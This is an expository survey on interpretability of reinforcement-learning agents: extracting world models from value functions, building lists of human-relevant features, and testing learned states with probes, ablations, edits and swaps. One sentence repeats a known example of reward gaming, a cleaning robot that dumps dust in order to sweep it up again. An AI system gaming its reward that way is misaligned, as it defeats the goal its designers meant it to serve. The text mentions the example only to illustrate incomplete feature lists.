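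When two states have the same value, an agent's values may not be enough to determine which one a move leads to. Suppose there are no parcels, and an episode ends with a reward of 1 when the courier reaches cell 2. Cells 1 and 3 are both one step away, so they have the same value. Going right in cell 3 leaves the courier where it is, but the values would be the same if the move took it to cell 1. Adding a second goal, reaching cell 1, gives the two cells different values, so the two outcomes can be distinguished.

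In general, every goal $g$ supplies one equation for each state and action:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big] = Q_g(s,a)$$

Here the reward depends on the state in which the agent arrives, and the $V_g$ term drops out if arriving ends the episode. Put the square brackets into a matrix $M$, with one row per goal and one column per state, and the equations become a linear system:

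$$M\,P(s,a) = Q(s,a)$$

With the goals "reach cell 1", "reach cell 2" and "reach cell 3", the system for going right in cell 3 is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0.81 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.81 & 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} p_1 \\ p_2 \\ p_3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.81 \\ 0.9 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its only solution is $(0, 0, 1)$: the courier stays in cell 3. The middle row alone rules out cell 2, because the probabilities add up to 1, but allows any split between cells 1 and 3.

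P-learning starts from a guess $P_0$ and reduces the error in these equations step by step. In the finite case it converges to

$$P_\infty = M^{+}Q + (I - M^{+}M)\,P_0$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse, which acts as an ordinary inverse when $M$ has one. The last term is the part of the guess that the values never correct. With "reach cell 2" as the only goal and an even split between cells 1 and 3 as the guess, P-learning would return the even split.

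In a finite world without chance, one goal is enough to identify the true model for almost every reward function, because the columns of $M$ only have to differ. The exceptions are rewards that produce ties, and adding a little random noise to the rewards removes the ties. In a world with chance, as many goals as states are enough, again for almost all rewards. If each action has at most $N$ possible outcomes and these are known, $N-1$ goals are enough. Extra policies or discount factors can't generally replace extra goals. Many models can normally share the same values (value equivalence), but under these conditions only the true model has them.

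The dynamics are unique only if the goals together distinguish every state from every other, and an agent that must get the values right for all those goals can merge few states. P-learning also needs a description of the true state to start with, so it recovers how the states connect but not which variables to use. To get a compressed state, a researcher would still have to apply the splitting procedure for bisimulation to the recovered model.

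### How well it works

The experiments in *Inverting the Bellman Equation* judge a recovered model partly by training a new policy inside it, for goals the original agent never had. FourRooms is a grid of 68 cells in four connected rooms:

- Without chance, one goal with noisy rewards recovered the dynamics perfectly.
- With wind that turned half of all moves by 90 degrees, policies trained in a model from four goals came within about 1% of the best return. The calculation assumed that each move ends in the same cell or a neighbouring one.
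- With four cells that teleport the agent to a random place in the opposite room, 20 goals brought the new policies within about 0.1%. The theorem guarantees success only with 68.

In Reacher, the two-jointed arm has continuous angles and speeds, so the theory requires infinitely many goals of the kind used, but four goals for the position of the fingertip worked. The agent's values were poor, with a normalised error of 0.57, yet the model's error was 0.00012. That figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the calculation starts from a guess close to "nothing moves", which is nearly right if the joints move little in one step. The new policies are better evidence, because they did almost as well as possible at reaching a more distant point, a given pair of joint angles and a given pair of joint speeds, even though no training goal had involved speed.

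Across 42 network sizes, the rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of the model extracted from it was −0.98, so agents that performed better almost always had more accurate models. Every agent had the same task and the same four goals. A larger network may learn better values, which would both raise the return and improve the extracted model.

In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley, one agent was trained with four positions as goals and another with four speeds. The models extracted from them had errors of 0.0067 and 0.0072, but differed from each other by only 0.00017. The paper treats this as evidence that agents with different goals can encode nearly the same model of the world. But since the two models share most of their error, some of the similarity could come from the extraction, which used the same settings for both.

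| Method | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised bottlenecks | The network's activations, the means to alter it, and new runs | A machine that chooses similar actions |
| Hudák and colleagues' controllers | Recorded observations and actions, plus the environment's rules to compute an exact score | A machine with a chosen number of memory states |
| P-learning | Action values, policy and rewards for every goal, and the true state variables | Transition probabilities |

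P-learning does not cover agents that can't see the full state, or agents without action values. When only an agent's choices can be observed, *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that a policy that does well enough on a large set of goals determines an approximate model of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to hidden states and to agents that choose at random, although random choices yield a less accurate model. A policy that is best for one reward gives only partial information about the environment, and *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) works out how much.

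### Does the agent compute with it?

P-learning proves that an agent's values determine the dynamics, but the network may only turn a state and a goal into a number, without containing a model of those dynamics. Similarly, a reader could reconstruct much of a road map from a table of driving times between towns, even though the table contains no map and looking up a time doesn't require one.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) changed one detail at a time in situations from Crafter, a survival game, and recorded how a model-free agent's value estimate changed. They conclude that the value function forms a world model. These tests show what the estimate depends on, but a large enough lookup table would give the same results.

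Finite-state machines reflect the agent's own computation somewhat more closely. The network with bottlenecks inserted runs on the rounded codes, but it differs slightly from the original network, especially after further training. The controllers that Hudák and colleagues extract only imitate recorded actions, so their three memory states need not correspond to anything inside the agent.

Settling the question requires intervening on the original network's activations, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent. Their probes had already located the agent's plans in the network. A matrix of transition probabilities doesn't show where in the network to intervene, so a researcher would first have to find a location.

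## Where do lists of human-identified features come from?

Checking a learned state against human judgement requires a list of the features that people consider relevant. At least three different lists could be used, and they are easy to confuse. In the courier world, the simulator stores the cell, the parcel and the wall's colour. A person asked what matters would probably name only the cell and the parcel. Someone who plays the courier well may use only the parcel, because the best action never depends on the cell.

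The choice of list can decide the result of the comparison. A minimal reward-sufficient state records the cell and the parcel. It seems to be missing information when judged against the simulator's variables, and to include something unnecessary when judged against what the player uses. It exactly matches only the list of what people say matters, and in a larger world that match would be a coincidence.

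### Variables named by programmers and experts

The simulator's variables are the easiest list to get, because programmers had to name them to write the simulator, and the program gives their exact values at every step. For some Atari games, researchers have since named the variables stored in memory. But a simulator needs many variables to run. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes each moment of a robot arm simulation with 97 numbers, which cover the positions and rotations of the arm's joints and the objects around it. For carrying a cup, the researchers named four features: the distance to the table, whether the cup is upright, the distance to a laptop and the distance to a person. A program can calculate all four from the 97 numbers, but the simulator doesn't mark them as important.

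Designers also leave out relevant features. Bobu, Peng and colleagues reviewed more than 100 robotics papers in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (2023) and consider it unrealistic to name in advance every feature that may matter to a person. They repeat a well-known example in which a cleaning robot's only feature is the amount of dust it collects, so its best policy is to dump the dust and sweep it up again. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) adds that hand-built features help only if they are correct.

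Experts know a task better than most designers, but much of what they know has become automatic. According to *An Opportunity for Cognitive Task Analysis in Neonatal Resuscitation*, medical experts who explain a procedure to novices typically leave out about 70% of the decisions it requires. In *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers studied such omissions by filming three experts teaching an emergency procedure for opening the airway, then interviewing them about it.

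Interviews of this kind are part of *cognitive task analysis*. *A competency framework for colonoscopy training derived from cognitive task analysis techniques* lists the usual methods, including watching experts work, asking them to think aloud, prompting their memory with questions and reviewing critical incidents. In one assessment of surgical teaching, experts described an average of 22% more steps when prompted in this way. Steps are not the same as decisions, but an improvement of that size would still leave most of a 70% gap.

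### Where players look

Eye tracking doesn't depend on what people can put into words. For *Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), four amateur players played 20 Atari games for 117 hours while a tracker recorded their gaze 1,000 times per second. The tracker's average error was 0.40 degrees of visual angle, less than 1% of the screen's size.

The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key. At full speed, people react about a quarter of a second late, so the action recorded with a frame is a response to an earlier one. They also miss things. In one example from Freeway, a game about guiding a chicken across a road, a player was watching a red car, and 205 milliseconds later a pink one hit the chicken. Pausing gives players time to look at everything they want to see before they act.

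These recordings show precisely where players look, but not what information they use. Players can follow an object in their peripheral vision or remember it, and they can stare at something that doesn't affect their next move. In *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*, Krauss and Yairi (2025) therefore used the players' actions instead. For each of six games in the same data, they trained two networks together. The first takes the screen as input and marks parts of a 21 × 21 grid as relevant. The second predicts the player's action from the marked parts, with pieces of another, randomly chosen frame mixed into the unmarked parts. A penalty limits how much the first network marks. Depending on the game, 2% to 8% of the grid was enough to reach at least 97% of the best accuracy.

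Krauss and Yairi then compared these regions with a map of where players had looked during the previous three seconds. On their scale, random overlap scores 1. The regions derived from human actions scored 3.75, regions derived in the same way from trained agents scored 3.25, and marking the centre of the screen scored 2.92. With only six games, neither difference from the human score is statistically significant. In the racing game Enduro, marking the centre of the screen scored 5.05, higher than the 3.36 for the regions from human actions. Enduro players tend to look far up the road, while those regions also include the player's own car.

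A second experiment showed a clearer difference between the two maps. Krauss and Yairi trained new agents that received only part of the screen, and scored them on a scale where random play is 0 and an agent with the full screen is 1.

| What the agent receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full screen | 1.00 |
| Regions derived from human actions | 1.10 |
| Everything except those regions | 0.68 |
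| Regions where people look, same total area | 0.52 |

The lead over the full screen could be due to chance, but the gap between the regions from actions and the regions from gaze is too large for that. An agent that sees only the regions people look at lacks information it needs.

This doesn't prove that players used everything in the regions derived from their actions, because a region can help predict an action even if the player didn't notice it. The first network also sees the whole screen, so its choice of regions can pass on information about the parts it hides. The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because neighbouring frames from the same four players could be in both the training and test data. A reward-sufficient state can contain more than these regions do without being wrong, since it has to predict more than the player's next action.

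People may also look more at what matters in the near future than at what matters later. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared human gaze with the parts of the screen that affect an agent's choices. According to Krauss and Yairi's summary, the two were more similar when the agent's discount factor was 0.9 than when it was 0.99. The lower value gives distant rewards less weight.

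Hiding what people look at is a direct way to find out whether they use it. Hagemann, Schorer and colleagues did this in *Visual perception in fencing*, where 30 fencers and 32 sports students predicted where filmed attacks would land. The top fencers looked mainly at the opponent's upper trunk, and their predictions got worse when the video covered it. They were therefore using the area they looked at, which their eye movements alone couldn't have shown.

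### What people keep in mind while planning

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, asked which parts of a problem people represent at all. Their participants moved a dot to a goal through mazes on an 11 × 11 grid. Each maze had seven obstacles, all in plain view. The theory assumes that people plan with a subset $c$ of the obstacles and ignore the others. The value of a subset is

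$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the plan made with that subset works in the *real* maze and $|c|$ is the number of obstacles in it. Every move costs 1, so an obstacle is worth including roughly when ignoring it would cost more than one extra move.

Ho and colleagues tested the theory in three ways:

- *Awareness:* 161 people solved twelve mazes and rated on an eight-point scale how aware they had been of each obstacle.
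- *Recall:* 78 people planned a route before the obstacles disappeared. Afterwards they saw two obstacles and had to pick the one that had been in the maze. Some of the obstacles mattered for the plan but lay far from the best route.
- *Uncovering:* the obstacles were hidden from the start, and people revealed them one at a time by moving the mouse over them.

The theory helped to predict the results of all three, even after Ho and colleagues accounted for ten other explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the route. They also ran two control groups for the memory tests. One saw the same patterns for the same length of time while watching for a red dot, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along somebody else's route. The control groups' memories did not fully explain what the planners remembered.

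This is close to a human version of a small sufficient state, because people seem to keep what the plan needs and drop much of the rest. But they may not be choosing the best subset. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, reanalysed the data with a model that imagines a route step by step and adds an obstacle only when the route is about to run into it. The new model's correlation was about the same as the old model's on the recall test (0.95 against 0.93), but much higher on the two uncovering experiments (0.88 against 0.65 and 0.95 against 0.74). If the new model is right, what people represent depends partly on which route they happen to try first, and they can miss an obstacle that would matter on another route.

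Awareness ratings can also put an obstacle on the list because of its position. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* found that people who were aware of an obstacle also tended to report awareness of its nearest neighbours, whether or not these mattered for the plan. The strength of this effect varied considerably between people, which is a good reason not to rely on one or two people's ratings.

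Both theories use the task to predict what people attend to. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) instead uses people's behaviour to infer what they attended to.

### Comparing and teaching

People who can't name the features of a good movement may still be able to tell which movements are alike. In *SIRL*, people watch three movements of a robot arm and pick the two most similar. A network is then trained to give those two movements codes that are closer to each other than to the code of the third. Ten people answered 100 of these questions each, and the resulting code predicted the two features under study, distance to the table and distance to the laptop, about twice as well as an untrained network's code did.

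The researchers had explained both features to the participants beforehand, so the study doesn't show that the method can discover features nobody has named. They acknowledge they "almost 'engineered'" what people had in mind. Some participants also found it hard to weigh the two features against each other, or judged the same movements differently when they saw them from another camera angle.

People can also teach one feature at a time. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a person moves a robot arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop outwards. Twelve people who were new to the method gave ten demonstrations for each of three features. The features the robot learned from these demonstrations were much closer in quality to those taught by the researchers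 than to those of an untrained network.

The same work also gives the robot a way to detect that the list is incomplete. When a person pushes the arm, the robot calculates how efficiently the push changes the features it already has. If its only feature is height above the table, a sideways push away from the laptop changes that feature very inefficiently. The person probably cares about something else, so the robot asks for a demonstration.

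### Can people say what they use?

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people can report with some accuracy how much weight they give each attribute when making a choice. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films described by nine attributes, then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between the reported weights and those estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes.

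The difference may be that these nine attributes were already named on the screen and that people had time to think. A surgeon or a fencer has to find the features as well as weigh them. People are probably better at judging a good list of features than at writing one.

A language model can also draft the list. It can produce a hundred candidates in a minute, and people can then strike out the bad ones. But people spot wrong entries more easily than missing ones, and they may stop looking once they have seen a plausible list. Because a language model learns largely from what people have written, its suggestions should be treated like people's statements about which features matter, not as evidence of which features people use.

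### Making the list

A few precautions make a list much more useful for testing a learned state:

1. Fix the task, the reward and the range of actions first. A person may want the robot to keep a full mug away from the laptop but not mind where it carries an empty one. In the mazes, a new start or goal can make a decisive obstacle irrelevant.
2. Finish the list before anyone examines the learned state. Otherwise it is tempting to add whatever the probes happen to find.
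3. Have several people write their lists separately, before they see each other's or a language model's. For interviews with surgical experts, the *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* gives a typical number of more than 15, or as many as it takes until nothing new comes up.
4. Ask about particular moments ("what would have changed your mind here?") as well as the task in general.
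5. Pool the candidates, add some simulator variables that nobody named, and have every rater mark each one as relevant or not.
6. Where possible, hide or change a variable and see whether people act differently. Mark on the list which entries have passed this test.

The fifth step calls for a measure of agreement, and the plain percentage is misleading when most candidates are irrelevant. Suppose two raters go through 100 variables and each marks five as relevant. Even if they pick entirely different ones, they agree on 90 of the 100. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

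$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater says yes. In the example, $p_e = 0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905$, so $\kappa$ is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If the raters share three of their five choices, they agree on 96 variables and $\kappa$ rises to 0.58. Related measures, such as Fleiss' kappa, handle more than two raters.

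A low kappa often means that the raters understood the task differently, so it is worth checking this before testing any agent. The disputed variables should stay on the list with a note of who chose them, because a learned state that contains one of them may agree with only half the raters. A high kappa is reassuring, but raters with the same training can all overlook the same variable.

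## How do you test whether a learned state matches the human features?

Whether a learned state matches a list of human features is really four questions:

- *Presence:* can someone work out each feature from the learned state?
- *Use:* does the agent's output depend on the feature?
- *Sufficiency:* do the listed features predict reward as well as the learned state does?
- *Distinctions:* do the state and the list treat the same situations as different?

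The answers can differ even in the courier world. For example, an encoder could output a single number $d$, the number of actions until the next reward under the best policy, and a policy could go right if $d$ is 3 or less and left otherwise.

| $d$ | Cell | Parcel | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Yes | Right |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | Right |
| 3 | 1 | Yes | Right |
| 4 | 2 | No | Left |
| 5 | 3 | No | Left |

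This state is reward-sufficient and minimal because it separates the five situations and ignores the wall. A person would list the cell and the parcel as features.

### Is the feature present?

The usual test is a probe, which the researcher trains on some of the recorded states and scores on the rest. For a number such as the cell, the score is normally

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat y)^2}{\sum (y - \bar y)^2}$$

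where $y$ is the true value, $\hat y$ the probe's answer and $\bar y$ the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1 and a probe that always answers with the average scores 0. A probe that does worse than the average gets a negative score.

Suppose all five situations are equally common, as they are under the best policy. A linear probe, which can only multiply $d$ by a constant and add another, then scores exactly 0 on position, because the cell goes 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 as $d$ rises from 1 to 5 and the best straight line is flat. A probe that can bend its line once reads position without error, since position equals $|d-3|+1$. A single cut-off at 3.5 is enough to read the parcel, much as it was when the code was the value. No probe can read the wall's colour, because the wall is red half the time and blue half the time at every value of $d$.

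The linear probe fails because of how the encoder represents the five situations. If each situation had its own coordinate, a linear probe could read the cell perfectly by weighting the coordinates 3, 2, 1, 2 and 3. Similarly, in the trained models of *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026), an extra training target made position in a two-room environment harder for a linear probe to read but easier for a small neural network.

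A neural network isn't always a good choice of probe, because a flexible probe may learn the answer by itself, with little help from the state. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk on ELMo, an early language model whose internal numbers allow a probe to tell nouns from verbs. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appears, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Grammar doesn't help with this *control task*, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

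| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes score about equally well on the real tags. The large network predicts random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network reduced this problem, but dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not do so reliably.

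The control task for the courier assigns a random yes or no to each of the five situations. A lookup table learns any such labels perfectly, so its selectivity is zero. A probe with a single cut-off gets 85% right on average over the 32 possible labellings, compared with 100% for the parcel. Low selectivity doesn't show that a feature is absent, since the lookup table also recovers the cell perfectly, and the cell really is in $d$. Barez and colleagues take low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell what the probe has exploited.

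*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the method's assumption that a representation can't help a probe learn random labels. A state that makes each word easy to recognise helps the probe memorise those labels, and the memorisation is then attributed to the probe alone. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes the word itself easier to identify.

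Two more baselines are easy enough to run that there is little reason to omit them: the same probe on the raw input and on an untrained copy of the network. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) ran both on IRIS, a model that learns to simulate Atari games. For the paddle in Breakout, a linear probe scored 0.999 on both IRIS and raw pixels, so training had no room to make the paddle more readable. For the ball's horizontal position, the probe scored 0.85 on IRIS and −1.31 on pixels. The pixels already contain the ball, so IRIS added no information about its position, but training made that position readable by a linear probe.

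The held-out data also has to exclude frames next to the training frames. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) puts each episode entirely in either the training set or the held-out set, and reports each error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels.

None of this catches a probe that reads the wrong variable. When a driver waits at a red light, the car ahead has usually stopped too, so a probe for "red light" may be reading "stopped car". The best remedy is to test the probe when only one of the two is present, such as at a green light with a broken-down car in front. If such moments are too rare, the researcher can hold the suspected variable fixed. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) did this for probes that predict whether copying a language model's hidden state into another run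 will succeed. Copying succeeds more often for states from early in the chain of reasoning, so a probe could score well by reading only a state's position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed this control, so they were reading more than position. For the courier, the equivalent is to compare situations within one cell. The parcel changes $d$ from 4 to 2 in cell 2 and from 5 to 1 in cell 3, so a probe for the parcel doesn't depend on the cell.

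### Does the agent use it?

A learned state can contain a feature that makes no difference to performance. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared several models on pushing a T-shaped block. Linear probes read the true state about equally well from every model except one whose state had collapsed, with $R^2$ of 0.89 or 0.90. Yet the success rates of these models ranged from 49% to 93%.

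To find out which features an agent uses, a researcher has to change the state and check how the agent's outputs change. Changing $d$ from 1 to 2 corresponds to moving the courier from cell 3 to cell 2, and the courier still goes right. Changing $d$ from 2 to 4 corresponds to removing the parcel, and the courier turns left. The action therefore depends on the parcel but not on the cell. A forecast of value depends on both, since the change from 1 to 2 lowers it from 2.44 to 2.20. A report that an agent "uses" a feature should therefore specify which output depends on that feature.

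In a real network the feature has no dial of its own, and researchers have three main ways to get at it.

**Ablating** means deleting the feature. The common version takes the direction $w$ that a linear probe found (scaled to length 1) and removes it from the state $h$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that if performance drops after deleting what a probe reads, this doesn't prove that the network needed the feature, nor does unchanged performance prove that the feature was unused. Suppose a courier's state stores the parcel feature as two identical numbers, and the probe reads the first. Deleting that number disables the probe, but the second number still contains the information. The courier then fails if its policy reads the first number, and performs as before if it reads the second.

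Training a new probe on the altered state shows whether the deletion actually removed the feature. Jiang tested this on small networks that track features such as the nesting depth of brackets, and the new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case. On the bracket task, deleting one direction lowered a network's accuracy by close to a third, even though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. The opposite error occurred with one pretrained model, where deleting a single direction lowered accuracy by 0.02%, which could be mistaken for proof that the model doesn't use the feature.

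Jiang fixes this by deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then comparing the loss in accuracy with the loss from deleting equally many random directions. Two pretrained language models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy this way, but under 3% when the deleted directions were random. The model with the 0.02% drop lost almost all its accuracy. Jiang also found that the layer where a probe reads a feature best is not the layer where deleting the feature reduces accuracy most, so probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layer to intervene on.

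The repaired method still removes only what a linear probe can read. A linear probe already does no better than chance at reading the cell from the courier's $d$, so the method would remove nothing. The researcher would then see no damage and might conclude that the courier's value forecast ignores the cell.

**Editing** means changing the feature to another value. The danger here is collateral damage. In the courier's state, the linear direction for "no parcel" is simply upwards, so a natural edit is to add 2 to $d$. This is what it does to the three situations with a parcel:

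- From $d=2$ to 4, the parcel disappears and the cell stays the same, as intended.
- From $d=1$ to 3, the parcel stays and the courier jumps from cell 3 to cell 1.
- From $d=3$ to 5, the parcel disappears but the courier also jumps from cell 1 to cell 3.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, propose two scores for such edits. *Completeness* is how fully the edit changes the target feature, and *selectivity* is how little it changes the others (this has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's use of the word). Separate *validation probes*, trained on other data, measure both. The overall score is the harmonic mean

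$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}$$

which is zero for an edit that does nothing, however selective that is. Adding 2 to $d$ removes the parcel in two cases of three and preserves the cell in one of three, for a reliability of 0.44. Replacing $d$ with $6-d$ is better. It swaps 1 with 5 and 2 with 4, keeps the cell every time, and fails only at $d=3$, which gives 0.80. No edit of this state can do better, because the courier always has a parcel in cell 1. The situation that a perfect edit would have to create doesn't exist, and the agent has never learned what to do in it.

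Canby and colleagues tested edits on BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. In a sentence like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should agree with "boy", not "keys", so an edit to the subject's grammatical number should not change the other noun's number. No method was reliable at every layer. At all layers, edits that set the feature to a different value worked better than edits that removed it, which is a good reason to change a feature's value rather than remove it when both are possible. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same three scores to newer language models.

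A change in behaviour also needs a baseline. Zhang pushed IRIS's activations along the directions that the probes had found, and larger pushes changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because larger pushes in almost any direction tend to disturb a network more. Pushes of the same size in random directions would show how much of the effect is specific to the feature.

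In **swapping**, the researcher runs the agent in two situations and copies the part of the state that represents the feature from one run (the donor) into the other, which avoids having to invent a value. If the courier is in cell 2 with a parcel in the receiving run and in cell 3 without one in the donor run, copying only the parcel feature should change $d=2$ to $d=4$, flip the action from right to left, and lower the value from 2.20 to 1.78. The share of swaps that produce the predicted result is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*.

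A feature rarely sits in its own set of neurons, so researchers first learn a reversible map that rearranges the state, swap some of the rearranged numbers, and map the result back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if this map may be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild assumptions any network matches any algorithm. In their experiments, swaps made with flexible maps were 100% accurate on a task that requires working out which of two people in a sentence receives something, even though the language models had random weights and couldn't do the task at all.

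Allowing only linear maps removes the problem, but it would also miss the cell in the courier's $d$. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose between these errors. It helps to report results for maps of increasing complexity and to run each on an untrained network as well. If a map works just as well on the untrained network, its success is not evidence about what the agent learned.

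### Is the list enough to predict reward?

So far the tests take one listed feature at a time. They can't reveal that the list is missing something. For that, the researcher predicts future reward from the whole list, adds the learned state to the inputs, and measures the improvement:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(\text{list and state}) - \text{score}(\text{list})$$

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) developed this comparison for language models in *Conditional probing*, to measure how much a layer helps predict a grammatical property beyond what the word's identity provides. Here, the human list replaces the word's identity, and future reward replaces the grammatical property. Comparing the state's score with the list's score would be misleading, because if each contains half of what matters, they score the same even though both are incomplete.

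If the target in the courier example is the number of actions until the next reward, adding the state always brings the score to 1, because the state contains exactly that number.

| Linear prediction of $d$ from | $R^2$ | Gain from adding the state |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Parcel | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Parcel and cell | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Parcel, cell and their product | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The gain of 0.25 in the second row is a real gap in the list. With only a yes or no to go on, no predictor can beat 0.75. The 0.16 in the third row is an artefact. Parcel and cell together determine $d$ completely, but a courier with a parcel gets closer to the reward as it moves right and a courier without one gets further away, and a weighted sum can't express this reversal. The product term can:

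$$d = \text{cell} + 2 + \text{parcel} \times (2 - 2\,\text{cell})$$

where parcel is 1 or 0. A researcher who stopped at the third row might spend weeks looking for a missing feature. So the predictor should be flexible enough to combine the features, which is the opposite of the advice for probes. There, the worry was a probe that does the work of the state. Here, the purpose is to give the list every chance.

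The top row shows that screening features one by one can miss a useful feature. The average $d$ is 3 in every cell, so the cell alone does not help predict $d$, even with the most flexible predictor. But when the cell is added to the parcel, it accounts for the remaining quarter of the variation.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, use an extreme version of the same effect to motivate their *completeness score*. A model receives a number of coin tosses and outputs whether the count of heads is odd. Someone who knows all the tosses but one can only guess, so a list that lacks a single toss has a completeness of zero. They define the score as

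$$\eta = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts} - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the full network} - \text{chance}}$$

If chance accuracy is 50%, the network's accuracy is 90% and the accuracy from the concepts alone is 80%, then $\eta = 30/40 = 0.75$. To find the accuracy from the concepts, Yeh and colleagues train a small network to turn the concept scores back into activations, then use the rest of the original network to make the prediction. The score therefore measures how much of *this network's* performance the concepts can support. The parcel alone has a completeness of 1 for the courier's choice of action but doesn't suffice for forecasting reward, so a report that gives only one of these results would be misleading.

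If adding the state to the list doesn't improve reward prediction, the list may still be incomplete, because the state may lack the same information. For example, an encoder and a person who both see only single images of a closed bag will both miss the parcel inside. Adding the history as a third input would reveal the omission. It also helps to run the comparison in reverse, predicting reward from the state and then adding the list. If the list improves a flexible predictor, the encoder has dropped something that people noticed.

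### Do the state and the list draw the same distinctions?

A learned state and a list of human features could each be enough to predict reward and still distinguish different situations, for instance because the list has unnecessary entries. One way to compare them is *representational similarity analysis*, a method from neuroscience that compares distances because the cells of two brains don't correspond one to one. The first step is to measure how far apart each pair of situations is in the learned state and put the distances in a square table, which *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* calls a dissimilarity matrix. The next is to make a second table from the human features, or from people's ratings of how different the situations are, and correlate the two. As *Representational geometry* points out, nobody needs to know which number in one system corresponds to which in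 the other. Differences in overall scale don't matter either, which *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* illustrates by comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, two cities of very different size.

The method does badly on the courier. If the human distance is the number of cells between two situations, plus 1 if only one of them has a parcel, its correlation with the distances in $d$ over the ten pairs is only 0.15, although the state and the list separate exactly the same situations. The biggest disagreement is over cell 3 with and without a parcel, which differ in one respect to a person but are at opposite ends of the scale in $d$. If the tables record only whether two situations are the same or different, and include both wall colours, they agree perfectly. A low correlation can therefore occur without a missing feature, if the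 state organises situations by time to reward and the person organises them by appearance.

Merge-and-split tests look at the distinctions directly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, start from a classical theorem about finite-state machines, which implies that two states are different exactly when some sequence of moves is possible from one and not from the other. They derive two tests:

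- *Compression:* give the model two routes that lead to the same state. It should allow the same continuations after both.
- *Distinction:* give it two routes that lead to different states. It should allow the continuations that are possible from only one of them after the right route and not after the other.

The test sequences have to be long enough to distinguish between states. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs until the board is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a model that ignores the position and picks columns at random makes legal moves over 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

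They then trained networks on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and linear probes could recover the current intersection from the networks' activations.

| Trained on | Probe for the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with varying traffic | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
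| Random routes | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three networks represented the location, but none reliably treated two routes to the same place as equivalent. As a result, replacing 10% of the turns with the legal turn the network ranked lowest reduced the first network's share of valid routes from 99% to 6%.

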